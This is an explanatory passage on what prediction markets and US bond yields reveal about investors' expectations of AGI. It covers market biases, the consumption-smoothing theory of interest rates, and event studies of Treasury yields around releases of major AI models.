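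Prices are especially likely to be too high for unlikely events. If the true chance is 5%, "no" is worth 81 cents today, so traders gain by betting against the event and waiting for the payout only if "yes" costs more than 19 cents. A market price of 15% could therefore persist. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) describes a separate bias in the same direction, which is that traders tend to overpay for long shots.

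Interest on open positions removes most of this problem. In December 2026, Kalshi paid 3.5% a year on cash and open positions to US users who kept an average balance of at least $250. A trader who could earn 4% safely elsewhere then gives up only half a percentage point a year by waiting, and the four-year contract is worth about 49 cents. But Kalshi can change the rate at any time, so a trader cannot count on it lasting until 2030.

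Polymarket pays 4%, but only on selected markets. Polymarket's *What are we doing?* listed 13 eligible events in March 2026, including the next US presidential election and a ceasefire in Ukraine, but none about AI.

Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem* shows the effect with a sports bet. The Seattle Seahawks' chance of winning the next Super Bowl was 8.5% on Kalshi and 10.5% on Polymarket, which paid no interest on that market. A trader who trusted Kalshi's price could buy "no" on Polymarket for 89.5 cents and expect to gain two cents. But holding it for nine months meant giving up almost three cents in Treasury interest. On most days, the Seahawks market had 25 to 30 times as much trading on Kalshi as on Polymarket. Interest may not be the only reason, since the two platforms attract different customers.

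The lost interest on Kalshi's AGI contracts is a few cents at most, which is too little to turn a 71% chance of an announcement before 2030 into a small one.

### Winning when money is useless

A "yes" share has another weakness if AGI could make money worthless, either by killing everyone or by making goods so plentiful that nobody needs to pay for them. Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving before the market's deadline, and that if it does, there is a one-in-five chance that a dollar will be useless. Ignoring the delay before the payout, "yes" is worth 40 cents to this trader and "no" is worth 50. If the two shares together cost a dollar, the trader will prefer "no" whenever "yes" costs more than about 44 cents. A market made up of such traders would therefore show about a 44% chance of AGI, even though they all thought the chance was 50%.

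The size of the effect depends on how bad or how strange traders expect AGI to be. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that humans are extinct five years after AGI at 1%, which would lower the price in this example by only a quarter of a cent. But their forecast has the same problem, because nobody would be around to reward a forecaster who correctly predicted extinction.

The distortion is also smaller in contracts on AGI announcements, because a company could announce AGI years before money lost its value, leaving winners plenty of time to spend their payouts. It should be largest in contracts on superintelligence or extinction.

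Some traders have the opposite motive. Metaculus forecasters expect only about 40% of the US population to have jobs five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60% in recent years, although just 28 people had answered that question. A worker who fears losing their job might buy "yes" as insurance and pay more than the odds justify. This would raise the price, counteracting the downward effect of fear of extinction.

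### Who decides that AGI has arrived

A prediction market's price reflects the chance that someone will rule that the event happened, which can differ from the chance that it happens. Suppose a capable system has a 50% chance of existing by the deadline and, if it exists, a 70% chance of being tested and accepted in time. A "yes" contract that pays $1 is then worth 35 cents, before any discount for the wait. Kalshi largely avoids this problem by relying on a company's exact words, but it then measures something less important.

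Contracts on AI capability need someone to judge the outcome, and they often depend on a test that nobody has arranged. Traders in *AGI When?* knew of no planned tests except one that Long Bets appeared committed to holding in 2029. Several also noted that a highly capable AI might fail such a test because its makers had trained it to be honest about being an AI.

Manifold's yearly AGI markets show how fragile judging can be. After their creator deleted the account that ran them, traders in *Will we get AGI before 2026?* had to discuss which criteria to use instead. According to Manifold, in November 2025 a moderator tied the 2029 version to *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*. The 2029 market will resolve "no" if the other market resolves "no" for 2028 and every earlier year.

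But the creator of that second market called its definition of AGI a work in progress and told people not to trade until it was settled. Some traded anyway. One later sold, saying that people should not bet on markets that depend on judgement calls. Another objected that the creator was betting in a market whose rules he could change. When careful traders leave for such reasons, the price increasingly reflects the views of people who have not read the rules.

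Polymarket's rules also allow an unclear result to pay something to both sides. Suppose traders see a 20% chance that a capability contract ends in an even split, and a 10% chance of "yes" if it doesn't. The price would be 18 cents, and a reader who took that as the probability of AGI would nearly double the traders' 10% estimate.

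## How would bond yields look if investors expected transformative AI?

A Treasury bond pays out whether or not anyone agrees that AGI has arrived, and investors have far more money at stake in its price than in any prediction market. But its terms do not mention AI, so inferring what its buyers believe about AI requires a theory of why people save. Chow and colleagues proposed one in their January 2023 essay and then developed it into an academic paper, which they were still revising in June 2026.

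The theory rests on consumption smoothing, people's wish to keep their spending steady over time. An extra $100 means more to a medical student than it will to the same person as a well-paid surgeon. A student who is sure of becoming a surgeon therefore has little reason to save, and one who expects to die before then has even less.

### From saving to the interest rate

Suppose a saver gives up one unit of consumption today to buy a bond that repays in T years. At a real interest rate r, compounded continuously, the bond pays e^(rT) units, where e is about 2.718. The saver has to decide what that payment is worth today.

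A payment due in T years is worth less today because people are impatient. If they discount future enjoyment at a yearly rate ρ (rho), the payment's value is multiplied by e^(−ρT). The saver might also not live to spend it. If δ (delta) is the yearly risk of human extinction, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−δT).

The saver may also be richer by then. If consumption grows at a rate g, it will be e^(gT) times as large after T years. Economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption becomes less valuable as people consume more, and a number θ (theta) sets how quickly its value falls. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra unit to them if θ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if θ is 2. After T years of growth, an extra unit is worth e^(−θgT) times as much as it is today.

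If the bond's payment were worth more to people than the unit they gave up, they would save more and the interest rate would fall. If it were worth less, they would save less and the rate would rise. The rate settles where the two are equal:

e^(rT) × e^(−ρT) × e^(−δT) × e^(−θgT) = 1

The exponents must add up to zero, so r = ρ + θg + δ.

Chow and colleagues' benchmark uses a time preference rate (ρ) of 1%, a preference for smoothing consumption over time (θ) of 1, and no extinction risk. With these values, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Real rates in their data had never gone above 5%.

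This version assumes that everyone knows how fast the economy will grow. Suppose instead that growth varies randomly from year to year around an average of g, with a standard deviation of σ (sigma). An extra dollar gains more value after a run of bad years than it loses after an equally long run of good ones. A bond that pays the same in both cases is therefore attractive as insurance, and savers accept a lower rate. If growth follows a bell curve, the full formula is:

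r = ρ + θg + δ − ½θ²σ²

The four terms stand for impatience, growth, extinction risk and uncertainty. (Readers who look up the originals will find different letters. The essay's σ is θ, and the paper's σ is 1/θ.)

The uncertainty term is tiny in normal times. With θ at 1 and yearly growth varying by two percentage points, it lowers the rate by 0.02 points. It is much larger if investors are unsure what permanent growth rate AI will bring, because an error about a permanent rate builds up year after year. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) derives a version of the formula for this case, in which the term grows in proportion to the bond's maturity. A standard deviation of five points in the permanent growth rate would lower a thirty-year yield by 3.75 points. News about AI that raised both expected growth and uncertainty could therefore move yields in either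 direction.

### Why prosperity and extinction look alike

In the formula, growth and extinction risk both raise yields, so a high yield would not show which one investors expected. Andrews and Farboodi explain this with the stochastic discount factor, which is the value today of one extra unit of consumption in a given future state. The average of this factor across all possible futures sets the price of a safe bond. The factor is zero after extinction and in a world so rich that nobody has any use for another dollar. Buyers who think either future is likely will pay less for the bond, which raises its yield.

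Stocks are harder to interpret, because a higher risk of extinction lowers their price. Faster growth brings larger dividends, but each dollar of dividends is worth less to shareholders who are already rich. For a share in the whole economy, the larger dividends outweigh this if θ is below 1, so higher expected growth raises prices. A steady stock market could then mean that investors expect nothing unusual, or that the effects of expected growth and extinction risk cancel out. If θ is above 1, higher expected growth also lowers prices.

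The argument about bonds requires only that people be consuming much more, or that humanity be extinct, before the bond matures, whether AI progress is gradual or sudden. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version of the essay, finds that growth also raises interest rates in models where people cannot insure themselves against every risk and in models with overlapping generations of savers.

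### Do real rates follow growth in practice?

Economists have often failed to find the link the formula predicts. Andrews and Farboodi cite several studies that found a modest or even negative relationship between growth and real rates, and point out that these studies used shorter-term rates, different measures of inflation, or both.

Short-term rates are a poor test because central banks control them. When a central bank raises rates, spending falls and the economy slows, so high rates and low growth appear together. The effect of growth on rates should be easier to see over a decade or more, because prices and wages have time to adjust.

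For this reason, Chow and colleagues compared ten-year real rates with professional forecasters' expectations of growth over the next ten years. For countries that issue inflation-linked bonds, they used the yields on those bonds, which are already real rates. For a wider sample, drawn from a survey covering 89 countries, they took ordinary bond yields and subtracted the forecasters' expected inflation and an estimate of each government's default risk.

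Among countries with inflation-linked bonds, one extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real rate about 0.6 points higher, compared with 0.2 points in the wider sample. The paper gives more weight to comparisons of changes over time, which remove lasting differences between countries. In these, a one-point rise in expected growth went with a rise in real rates of between 0.2 and 1 point, with an average of 0.53. In the simplest model, that average is an estimate of θ.

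These results support the direction of the effect better than its size. Changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. The data also contain nothing like transformative AI. The main analysis excluded cases where expected GDP growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, although most results held when those cases were included. A jump from 2% to 30% growth would be more than fifty times that cutoff.

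The comparisons also do not prove that growth expectations cause higher rates. The 2023 paper describes a planned test using announcements of new patents, which should change growth forecasts without affecting interest rates in other ways, but the test was unfinished. The abstract of the 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, states that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher long-term rates. Andrews and Farboodi describe the result in the June 2026 version as a positive correlation.

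Chow and colleagues also found that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds preceded faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. This pattern is based on few independent observations. The American data begin in 1999, so by 2022 they covered only two separate ten-year periods. If the pattern held, the US ten-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 would predict growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade, which is an ordinary rate, though Chow and colleagues warn against taking that number seriously.

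### What a chance of transformative AI does to a thirty-year bond

A worked example illustrates how strong the signal in yields should be. It uses the benchmark values of ρ and θ, but the arithmetic does not come from Chow and colleagues. A thirty-year zero-coupon bond pays $100 in today's purchasing power when it matures and nothing before then. If everyone expects 2% growth for the whole period, the bond yields 3% and costs $40.66.

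Now suppose investors become certain that growth will jump to 30% after ten years. The interest rate is 3% for the first ten years and 31% for the next twenty, an average of about 22%. The price of the bond falls to 15 cents.

Few investors would be certain of the boom, though. Suppose they see a 10% chance of it and a 90% chance of ordinary growth. They would price the bond by averaging what it is worth to them in each future. The bond would be nearly worthless in the boom, so a 10% chance of that outcome lowers the price by about 10%. Spread over thirty years, that discount adds only 0.35 percentage points to the yield. Averaging the two yields instead would wrongly suggest a rise of nearly two points.

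For a probability p, the yield increases by approximately −ln(1−p)/30, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives exact figures for the example.

| Probability of 30% growth from year ten | Price of the bond | Yield | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40.66 | 3.0% | – |
| 10% | $36.61 | 3.35% | 0.35 |
| 20% | $32.56 | 3.74% | 0.74 |
| 50% | $20.40 | 5.3% | 2.3 |
| 90% | $4.20 | 10.6% | 7.6 |
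| 100% | $0.15 | 21.7% | 18.7 |

Most of the increase in yields comes as the probability investors assign to transformative AI nears 100%. Raising that probability from 0% to 50% adds 2.3 percentage points, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 11. Low yields are therefore much stronger evidence against near-certainty than against a substantial chance.

A chance of extinction before the bond matures has almost the same effect as an equal chance of a boom, because the bond would be worth nothing instead of 15 cents. The probabilities in the table can therefore stand for the combined chance of a boom or extinction.

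The results for moderate probabilities hardly depend on when the boom starts or on the value of θ. If the boom started in year 25 instead of year ten, a 20% chance of it would still add 0.54 points. If θ were 0.5, close to the cross-country estimate, certainty of a boom would raise the yield from 2% to only 11%, but a 20% chance would still add 0.69 points. In each case the bond loses most of its value if the boom comes, and at moderate probabilities it makes little difference to the yield whether the loss is 75% or 99%.

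Shorter bonds are a better test of short timelines, because the discount is spread over fewer years. Suppose investors saw an even chance of 30% growth starting in three years, as some of the boldest AI forecasters might. The ten-year yield would then be 5.6 percentage points higher than without AI. The ten-year real yield was 2.95% in early December 2026, so the rate without AI would have to be about −2.7%. Even in early 2022, when rates were unusually low, the ten-year real rate was just below −1%. If the model is roughly right, the market as a whole almost certainly doesn't hold that view.

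A 20% chance of the same boom would add 1.9 points, so the rate without AI would have to be about 1.1%, which is low but plausible. Halperin drew a similarly limited conclusion in the Mercatus Center interview, where he said that interest rates rule out the most extreme scenario over a short horizon. He thought it would be hard to tell from rates even whether investors expected 5% growth.

### The unknown rate without AI

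To turn a yield into a probability, an analyst has to know what the yield would have been if nobody expected transformative AI. Nobody can observe that rate, and small differences in the estimate change the probability a lot. In May 2026 the thirty-year real yield averaged 2.73%, according to FRED. The formula implies about a 20% chance of a boom or extinction within thirty years if the rate without AI was 2%, and about a 40% chance if it was 1%. If it was 2.73% or higher, the yield is no evidence that investors see any chance of either.

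Past yields do not show which of these is right. According to FRED's annual figures, the thirty-year real yield averaged 1.8% in 2010, 0.9% in 2017, −0.2% in 2021, 1.8% in 2023 and 2.5% in 2025. Some of these changes are as large as the effect of a 50% chance of transformative AI, and several happened before most investors had given AI much thought.

Rachel and Smith, in *Are Low Rates Here to Stay*, examined an earlier and longer decline in real rates of about 4.5 percentage points and thought they could explain about four points of it. Slower expected growth played a part, but changes in people's willingness to save and invest mattered more. Ageing populations, rising inequality and cautious saving by emerging economies had increased the supply of savings, while cheaper machinery and lower public investment had reduced the demand for them. Attributing the whole decline to slower expected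 growth would have been badly wrong, and attributing the whole recent rise to AI would be a similar mistake.

The timing of the rise also counts against AI as the main cause. In FRED's monthly series, the yield rose from −0.44% in November 2021 to 1.71% in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About two thirds of the increase up to May 2026 therefore happened before ChatGPT drew most investors' attention to AI. The yield averaged 1.42% in January 2023, when Chow and colleagues published their essay, and reached 2.48% that October. By May 2026 it was only a quarter of a point higher, despite major advances in AI in the meantime.

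Even if AI caused that entire quarter of a point, the implied probability of a boom or extinction would rise from zero to only about 7%. If AI caused the whole increase between January 2023 and May 2026, the probability would be about a third. That estimate is generous, since central banks and government deficits also pushed yields up. The yield kept rising after May, and the 2.973% at which the Treasury sold thirty-year bonds in August would raise the estimate to 37%.

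Economists disagree about whether some forces other than AI are raising or lowering interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate over the natural rate of interest, the real rate at which monetary policy neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Stephen Miran, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued that tariffs and other recent fiscal policies were putting strong downward pressure on it. If he was right, the rate without AI could have been falling while the actual rate rose, and AI could explain more of the rise. AI would explain less of it if deficits were pushing the natural rate up.

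AI can also raise yields without anyone expecting a transformation. Companies that build data centers compete with other borrowers for savings, and their lenders need only expect to be repaid. A Reuters columnist cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment would total $7.6 trillion over five years, and suggested that this spending might be driving bond markets more than that month's oil shock. Halperin also thought that borrowing by AI companies was probably already raising rates.

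Uncertainty about the rate without AI weakens the argument less for high probabilities of transformative AI than for modest ones. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her detailed AI forecasts, put the median date for transformative AI at 2040. If bond investors had agreed with her in January 2023, the thirty-year real yield should have been at least 2.2 percentage points higher than without AI. The actual yield was 1.42%, so the rate without AI would have been about −0.8%. That is lower than any monthly average since the series began in 2010, so investors probably did not share her timeline.

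Comparing ten-year and thirty-year bonds gives another check, because many of the forces that move interest rates affect both. A 20% chance of a boom that starts after year ten would leave the ten-year yield unchanged and add 0.74 percentage points to the thirty-year yield. At the end of 2022, both real yields were 1.6%. Central banks were raising short-term rates at the time, which may have lifted the ten-year yield and hidden a gap. Still, there was no visible sign that investors expected something dramatic in the 2030s or 2040s.

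The design of TIPS could also hide some of the effect. Their principal falls when consumer prices fall, but at maturity the government always repays at least the original amount. If AI made goods so cheap that the price level halved over thirty years, this guarantee would double the purchasing power of the principal repaid on a newly issued bond, which is worth an extra 2.3 points a year. Investors who expected this would accept a lower quoted yield. But the guarantee has little value unless investors think prices could end up lower than when the Treasury issued the bond, and the gap of about two points between ordinary and inflation-protected yields suggests that they expect prices to rise.

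### New goods and the value of a dollar

The growth term in the formula assumes that a dollar matters less to people as they get richer. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, objects that growth also changes what a dollar can buy. Televisions, for example, have become cheaper and much better. If AI leads to far better products at today's prices, a dollar might bring more satisfaction in 2045 than it does now. People would then want to save more, and interest rates could fall as AGI approached.

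Chow and colleagues accept that this is possible. They cite work by the economist Philip Trammell showing that new goods can keep the value of extra consumption high no matter how rich people become. They also note that if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, a boom that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. Neither exception affects the extinction half of the argument, because people still have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money.

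A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a post that makes the same objection as Decker, replied that extra consumption has historically become less valuable as people get richer, and that new goods have slowed this decline but not reversed it. On this view, most investors who expected AI to make them much richer would still expect an extra dollar to matter less to them. Another commenter thought longer lives might be different, since a rich person might pay almost anything for another healthy century. The first commenter agreed that this could raise the value of future money, depending on how much the extra years cost.

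The objection matters even if it is only partly right. In the worked example, the boom reduces the value of the bond's payment by more than 99%. If new goods limited that loss to 50%, a 20% chance of the boom would add 0.35 percentage points to the yield instead of 0.74. An analyst who ignored new goods would infer from that increase that investors put the chance at only 10%.

### Do people who fear extinction save less?

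Many people who worry about AI still pay into pensions, with good reason. Savings are useless after extinction, so a careful person might plan only for futures in which humanity survives. Someone who borrowed heavily because they expected extinction would also be in serious trouble if it did not happen.

In the theory, a 20% risk of extinction over thirty years has the same effect as a yearly discount of 0.74 percentage points. A saver who takes that risk seriously would still save for retirement, but would put aside a little less or ask for a slightly higher return. Someone who plans only for the case where humanity survives is effectively setting δ to zero. If most investors do that, bond prices contain no information about extinction risk, however worried investors are.

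Studies of individuals suggest that people save and invest more when they expect to live longer. Chow and colleagues' paper reviews research from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. In a separate experiment there, people who had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in crops and livestock after researchers told them they would probably live longer than they thought. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

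These people were responding to their own risk of death. A parent who expects to die may save more to leave money to their children. Extinction removes that motive, so a risk of extinction could reduce saving more than an equal risk of individual death would. But the people in these studies had personal and concrete information, such as the result of a genetic test. A forecast about AI is far more abstract and may not affect behaviour in the same way.

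Nuclear war is the closest historical parallel, but accounts of the evidence conflict. The 2023 essay cites a few papers that found that people who thought nuclear conflict more likely saved less during the Cold War. The academic paper, published ten months later, instead reports that in the American evidence, greater fear of war went with higher saving. It also reports that across 19 rich countries, saving was lower where fear was greater. These are correlations from small samples, including a survey of 431 Americans, and the authors call them tentative.

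Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and people who expect to live through a disaster have a strong reason to save for it, which should lower interest rates. Fear of an AI-caused collapse that people survive should lower rates for the same reason, while fear of extinction from AI should raise them.

### An offsetting chance of stagnation

The worked example includes only two futures, a boom and ordinary growth. Investors may also see a chance that AI leaves them poorer, for instance if a failed investment boom causes a long slump, or if machines replace their labour and others collect the gains. Safe bonds are especially valuable in such a future, so a small chance of it can cancel the effect of a possible boom on yields.

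Suppose that in the bad future, bondholders' consumption does not grow for thirty years. If θ is 1, an extra dollar would then be worth 82% more to them than under ordinary growth. A 12% chance of this stagnation is enough to offset a 10% chance of 30% growth and leave the yield at 3%. If θ is 2, people dislike being poor more strongly, so a 4% chance of stagnation is enough.

Only the extra risk of stagnation from AI counts here, because the rate without AI already includes the ordinary risk. Economists have built this possibility into formal models. In one, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth and lowers the safe interest rate at the same time. Andrews and Farboodi also found that long-term yields fell around releases of new AI models. Under the simple argument, yields should have risen if each release made a boom seem more likely.

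The offset becomes less plausible as the probability of transformative AI rises. With θ at 1, offsetting a 50% chance of a boom would require about a 60% chance of stagnation, which is impossible because the two would add up to more than 100%. With θ at 2, the yield would stay the same if investors expected a 50% chance of a boom and a 22% chance of stagnation, but that would leave only a 28% chance that the next thirty years will be ordinary.

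## How do bond yields move when new AI models appear?

Nobody knows what long-term interest rates would be without AI, but that baseline probably changes little over a few weeks. If yields jump or fall when important AI news arrives, the news may be the reason. An event study therefore compares price changes around chosen news dates with price changes at other times. It uses many dates so that the effects of unrelated events tend to cancel out.

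The theory of consumption smoothing predicts that yields will rise when a new AI model makes a boom or extinction seem more likely. Andrews and Farboodi, economists at MIT and Cornell, found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell on average instead.

### Thirty releases from four companies

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new model, from ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. They chose these companies because their models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a leaderboard on which people choose between pairs of chatbot answers. They tracked yields for 15 trading days before and after each release, and again for 30 trading days before and after.

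After new AI models were released, average yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later. A ten-basis-point fall raises the price of a thirty-year zero-coupon bond by about 3%, a large move for one of the world's most heavily traded assets.

Yields usually began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks could explain some of this, since METR received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days early, and British and American government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its public release. But the same pattern would appear if companies happened to release models when yields were already falling for other reasons.

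Many of the windows also overlap. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, and three of those fall within a single week in November. Together the 30-day windows contain 1,830 days, more than twice the number of trading days in the period. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of every release whose window includes that day. This separates the releases cleanly only if they all have the same effect and the effects add up. Andrews and Farboodi accept that the method is imperfect but prefer it to ignoring the overlap.

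### Chance and the choice of test

Yields move for many reasons, so even 30 random dates would show some average rise or fall. A permutation test measures how large that random movement tends to be. Andrews and Farboodi repeated their analysis 5,000 times, each time with a new set of random trading days that matched the number of real releases in each calendar year. The p-value is the probability that random dates would produce a move at least as extreme as the real one.

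This test relies on release dates being as good as random within each year. That may be wrong, because one company's launch can prompt a rival to release its own model sooner. A time-shift test avoids this problem by keeping the real spacing between releases. It moves all the release dates together by up to 199 trading days in either direction, then checks whether yield movements around the true dates stand out from those around the shifted dates. The test needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to drop every release after 7 July 2025, which left 22 dates.

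Anyone who tests enough bonds will eventually find a small p-value by luck. To correct for this, Andrews and Farboodi compared the largest move among all the bonds they studied with the largest move in each random or shifted sample. The table shows the corrected p-values for all the releases together and for two groups of releases, split by how the Metaculus forecast for AGI changed around each release.

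| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| AGI date moved earlier (17) | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| AGI date moved later (13) | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Across all 30 releases, only one of the four results is significant at the usual 5% level, and neither 30-day result is significant even at 10%. Doubling each test's smaller p-value to correct for having tried two windows gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test, so the evidence that yields fall around releases in general is only suggestive.

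### When forecasters expected AGI sooner

The evidence is stronger for releases that seemed to bring AGI closer. Andrews and Farboodi compared Metaculus's median forecast date for the first "general" AI 15 trading days before and after each release. The date moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. Yields fell significantly only around the releases where the date moved earlier.

A significant result in one group but not the other does not prove that the groups differ, especially when the second has only 13 releases. A rank correlation is a more direct test. It ranks the releases by how much the AGI date moved and by how much yields moved, then measures how well the two rankings match. Over 15 days, the correlation was 0.59 for twenty-year Treasuries and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, where 1 is a perfect match. When the AGI date moved earlier, yields tended to fall.

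The corrected p-value for this result was 0.003, which probably overstates the strength of the evidence. The test treats the 30 releases as separate observations, but the releases of 12, 17 and 18 November 2025 have almost the same window and therefore almost the same changes in yields and forecasts. Over 30 days, the correlations were weak, and the corrected p-value was 0.441.

Yields also did not rise when the AGI date moved later, which is odd because if faster progress lowers yields, slower progress should raise them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the disappointing releases were good news in other ways. As evidence, they use another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040. The probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 "slower" releases and 1.3 points around the 17 "faster" ones.

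Little data supports this explanation. Forecasters have put the probability above 95% since autumn 2023, which leaves it almost no room to rise. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from releases in 2022 and 2023, and only two of the 13 slower releases date from those years.

### Other news and other markets

Some releases coincided with major financial events. GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and investors rushed into safe bonds. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis, leaving out one date at a time, and the results for the faster releases barely changed. The analysis still showed a fall in yields when they left out any two or three dates, though for some combinations the fall was no longer statistically significant.

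The fall in yields around faster releases remained significant for long-term bonds after controlling for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news. It also remained significant when the random dates were replaced with the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, Treasury auctions and official reports on inflation, jobs and retail sales. The fall appeared separately in 2022–2023, 2024 and 2025, but each period has too few releases to be convincing by itself.

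Yields on high-quality corporate bonds followed the same pattern as Treasury yields, but stocks showed no clear response. The S&P 500 and the share price of Nvidia, whose chips several leading AI companies use, moved much as they do around random dates, except for short stretches early in the window.

A flat index can hide gains and losses that offset each other. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured how closely each company's share price moved with growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 models. In the five days around releases from leading AI companies, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7%. After adjusting for other known influences on returns, they found a gap of 0.9%, which was only marginally significant. Stock investors therefore seem to react to new models, mainly by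 changing their view of which companies will gain.

### From a fall in yields to a belief

In the simple theory, yields fall if investors expect slower growth, become less certain about growth, or see a lower chance of extinction or unlimited plenty.

Andrews and Farboodi tried to separate these causes using forward rates, the interest rates that today's bond prices imply for future periods. If investors had become less certain about permanent growth, distant forward rates should have fallen more than nearer ones. Instead, inflation-protected forward rates 10 to 20 years ahead all fell by about the same amount, 0.098 percentage points per release. Greater uncertainty therefore seems to explain little of the fall.

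In the model, if only growth expectations changed, and investors' risk aversion has a standard value of 2, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. If only the yearly probability of an extreme outcome changed, the average release lowered it by 0.098 points. Both could also have changed.

Both readings become implausible when the releases are added up. On the first, thirty releases would have cut expected growth by 1.47 percentage points, so an economy that normally grows 2% a year would be expected to grow only about 0.5%. On the second, they would have cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.93 percentage points. Unless other news kept raising that chance, it must have started at 2.93% or higher, which implies at least a 26% chance of such an outcome in the decade from late 2032. Andrews and Farboodi themselves find the estimates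 surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

A comparison of ordinary and inflation-protected Treasuries also counts against the second reading. Both would be worthless after extinction or in a world of unlimited plenty, so a lower chance of either should raise their prices by the same proportion. But long-term ordinary Treasuries gained more than inflation-protected ones, which suggests that investors also came to expect less inflation in the long run.

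An event study measures a change in beliefs, not their starting level, so investors who thought transformative AI fairly likely and investors who had nearly dismissed it could produce the same result. Under the approximation used earlier for a thirty-year bond, a ten-basis-point fall in yield could mean that investors lowered their estimate of the chance of a boom or extinction from 50% to 48.5%, from 20% to 17.6%, or from 3% to almost nothing.

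Interpretations of Andrews and Farboodi's study have varied. In the first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), they used a simple model and concluded that new releases had led investors to expect less growth, less existential risk or both. A later version was titled *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution answered "No" when it posted the abstract. By July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi had concluded that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

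The Metaculus results make the blog's answer harder to defend. Yields fell mostly when forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier, so disappointment with AI is an unlikely cause unless bond investors and forecasters drew opposite conclusions from the same releases. But the newer interpretation also claims more than the data support. A move of ten basis points could also come from investors who expect AI to have a modest effect on inflation or government deficits, not a new Industrial Revolution.

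### Open and closed models

All 30 of the releases in the main analysis are closed models, which run on servers that their makers control. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own computers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeated the analysis with 24 closed and 23 open-weight models released between November 2022 and August 2025. The open-weight models came mainly from Meta, Mistral in France, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China.

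Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 13–18 basis points after releases of closed AI models and rose by 11–15 after releases of open ones. When Björkegren combined the two groups, the average effect was close to zero.

The rise in yields after open releases is less certain than the fall after closed ones. In a permutation test that used the median release, yields after open releases mostly stayed within the range that random dates would produce 90% of the time. Some estimates were also compatible with no rise once Björkegren controlled for other news, but the difference between open and closed releases remained large and significant after those controls.

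This result makes it harder to infer AI timelines from bond yields. Metaculus forecasts of AGI moved by similar amounts around both kinds of release. If bond investors were reacting mainly to how soon AGI would arrive, yields should have moved in the same direction both times. Investors may instead be reacting to who will profit from AI or how much companies will borrow to use it, since open models let many more firms build their own systems. The two kinds of release may also have happened to coincide with different market conditions.

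Björkegren also sorted the releases by how good the model was, how far it lagged behind the best one available and, for open models, whether it came from China. None of these factors consistently explained how yields moved, and the direction of the Metaculus forecast didn't either, though it had mattered a lot in Andrews and Farboodi's study.

The two papers may conflict less than this suggests. If open and closed releases move yields in opposite directions, sorting them together by the change in the AGI date could hide an effect within each group. Among closed models alone, yields appeared to fall more when the AGI date moved earlier, but the estimate was extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their list, yields still fell around the faster releases, but the statistical support was weaker.

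Researchers also have to decide which models are important and when each came out. According to MIT Sloan, an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper used 15 dates from five companies. Both teams include xAI's Grok 1.5, but Björkegren dates it to 28 March 2024 and Andrews and Farboodi to 15 May, so the 15-day windows around the two dates do not overlap. With so few releases, a handful of such choices could change which results are significant.

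### AI news and the rise in real rates since 2020

Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI is raising the natural rate of interest. Governor Michael Barr has raised his long-run estimate slightly because of higher productivity. Chair Kevin Warsh argues that AI will hold down inflation, which would let the Fed keep rates lower.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tested whether news about AI had pushed up the natural rate. They used four models that estimate, from bond prices, the short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. The models remove the extra return that investors demand for holding long-term bonds, and two also adjust for how hard inflation-protected bonds are to trade. From their lowest points in 2020 or 2021 to the end of September 2025, the four estimates rose by 96 to 147 basis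 points.

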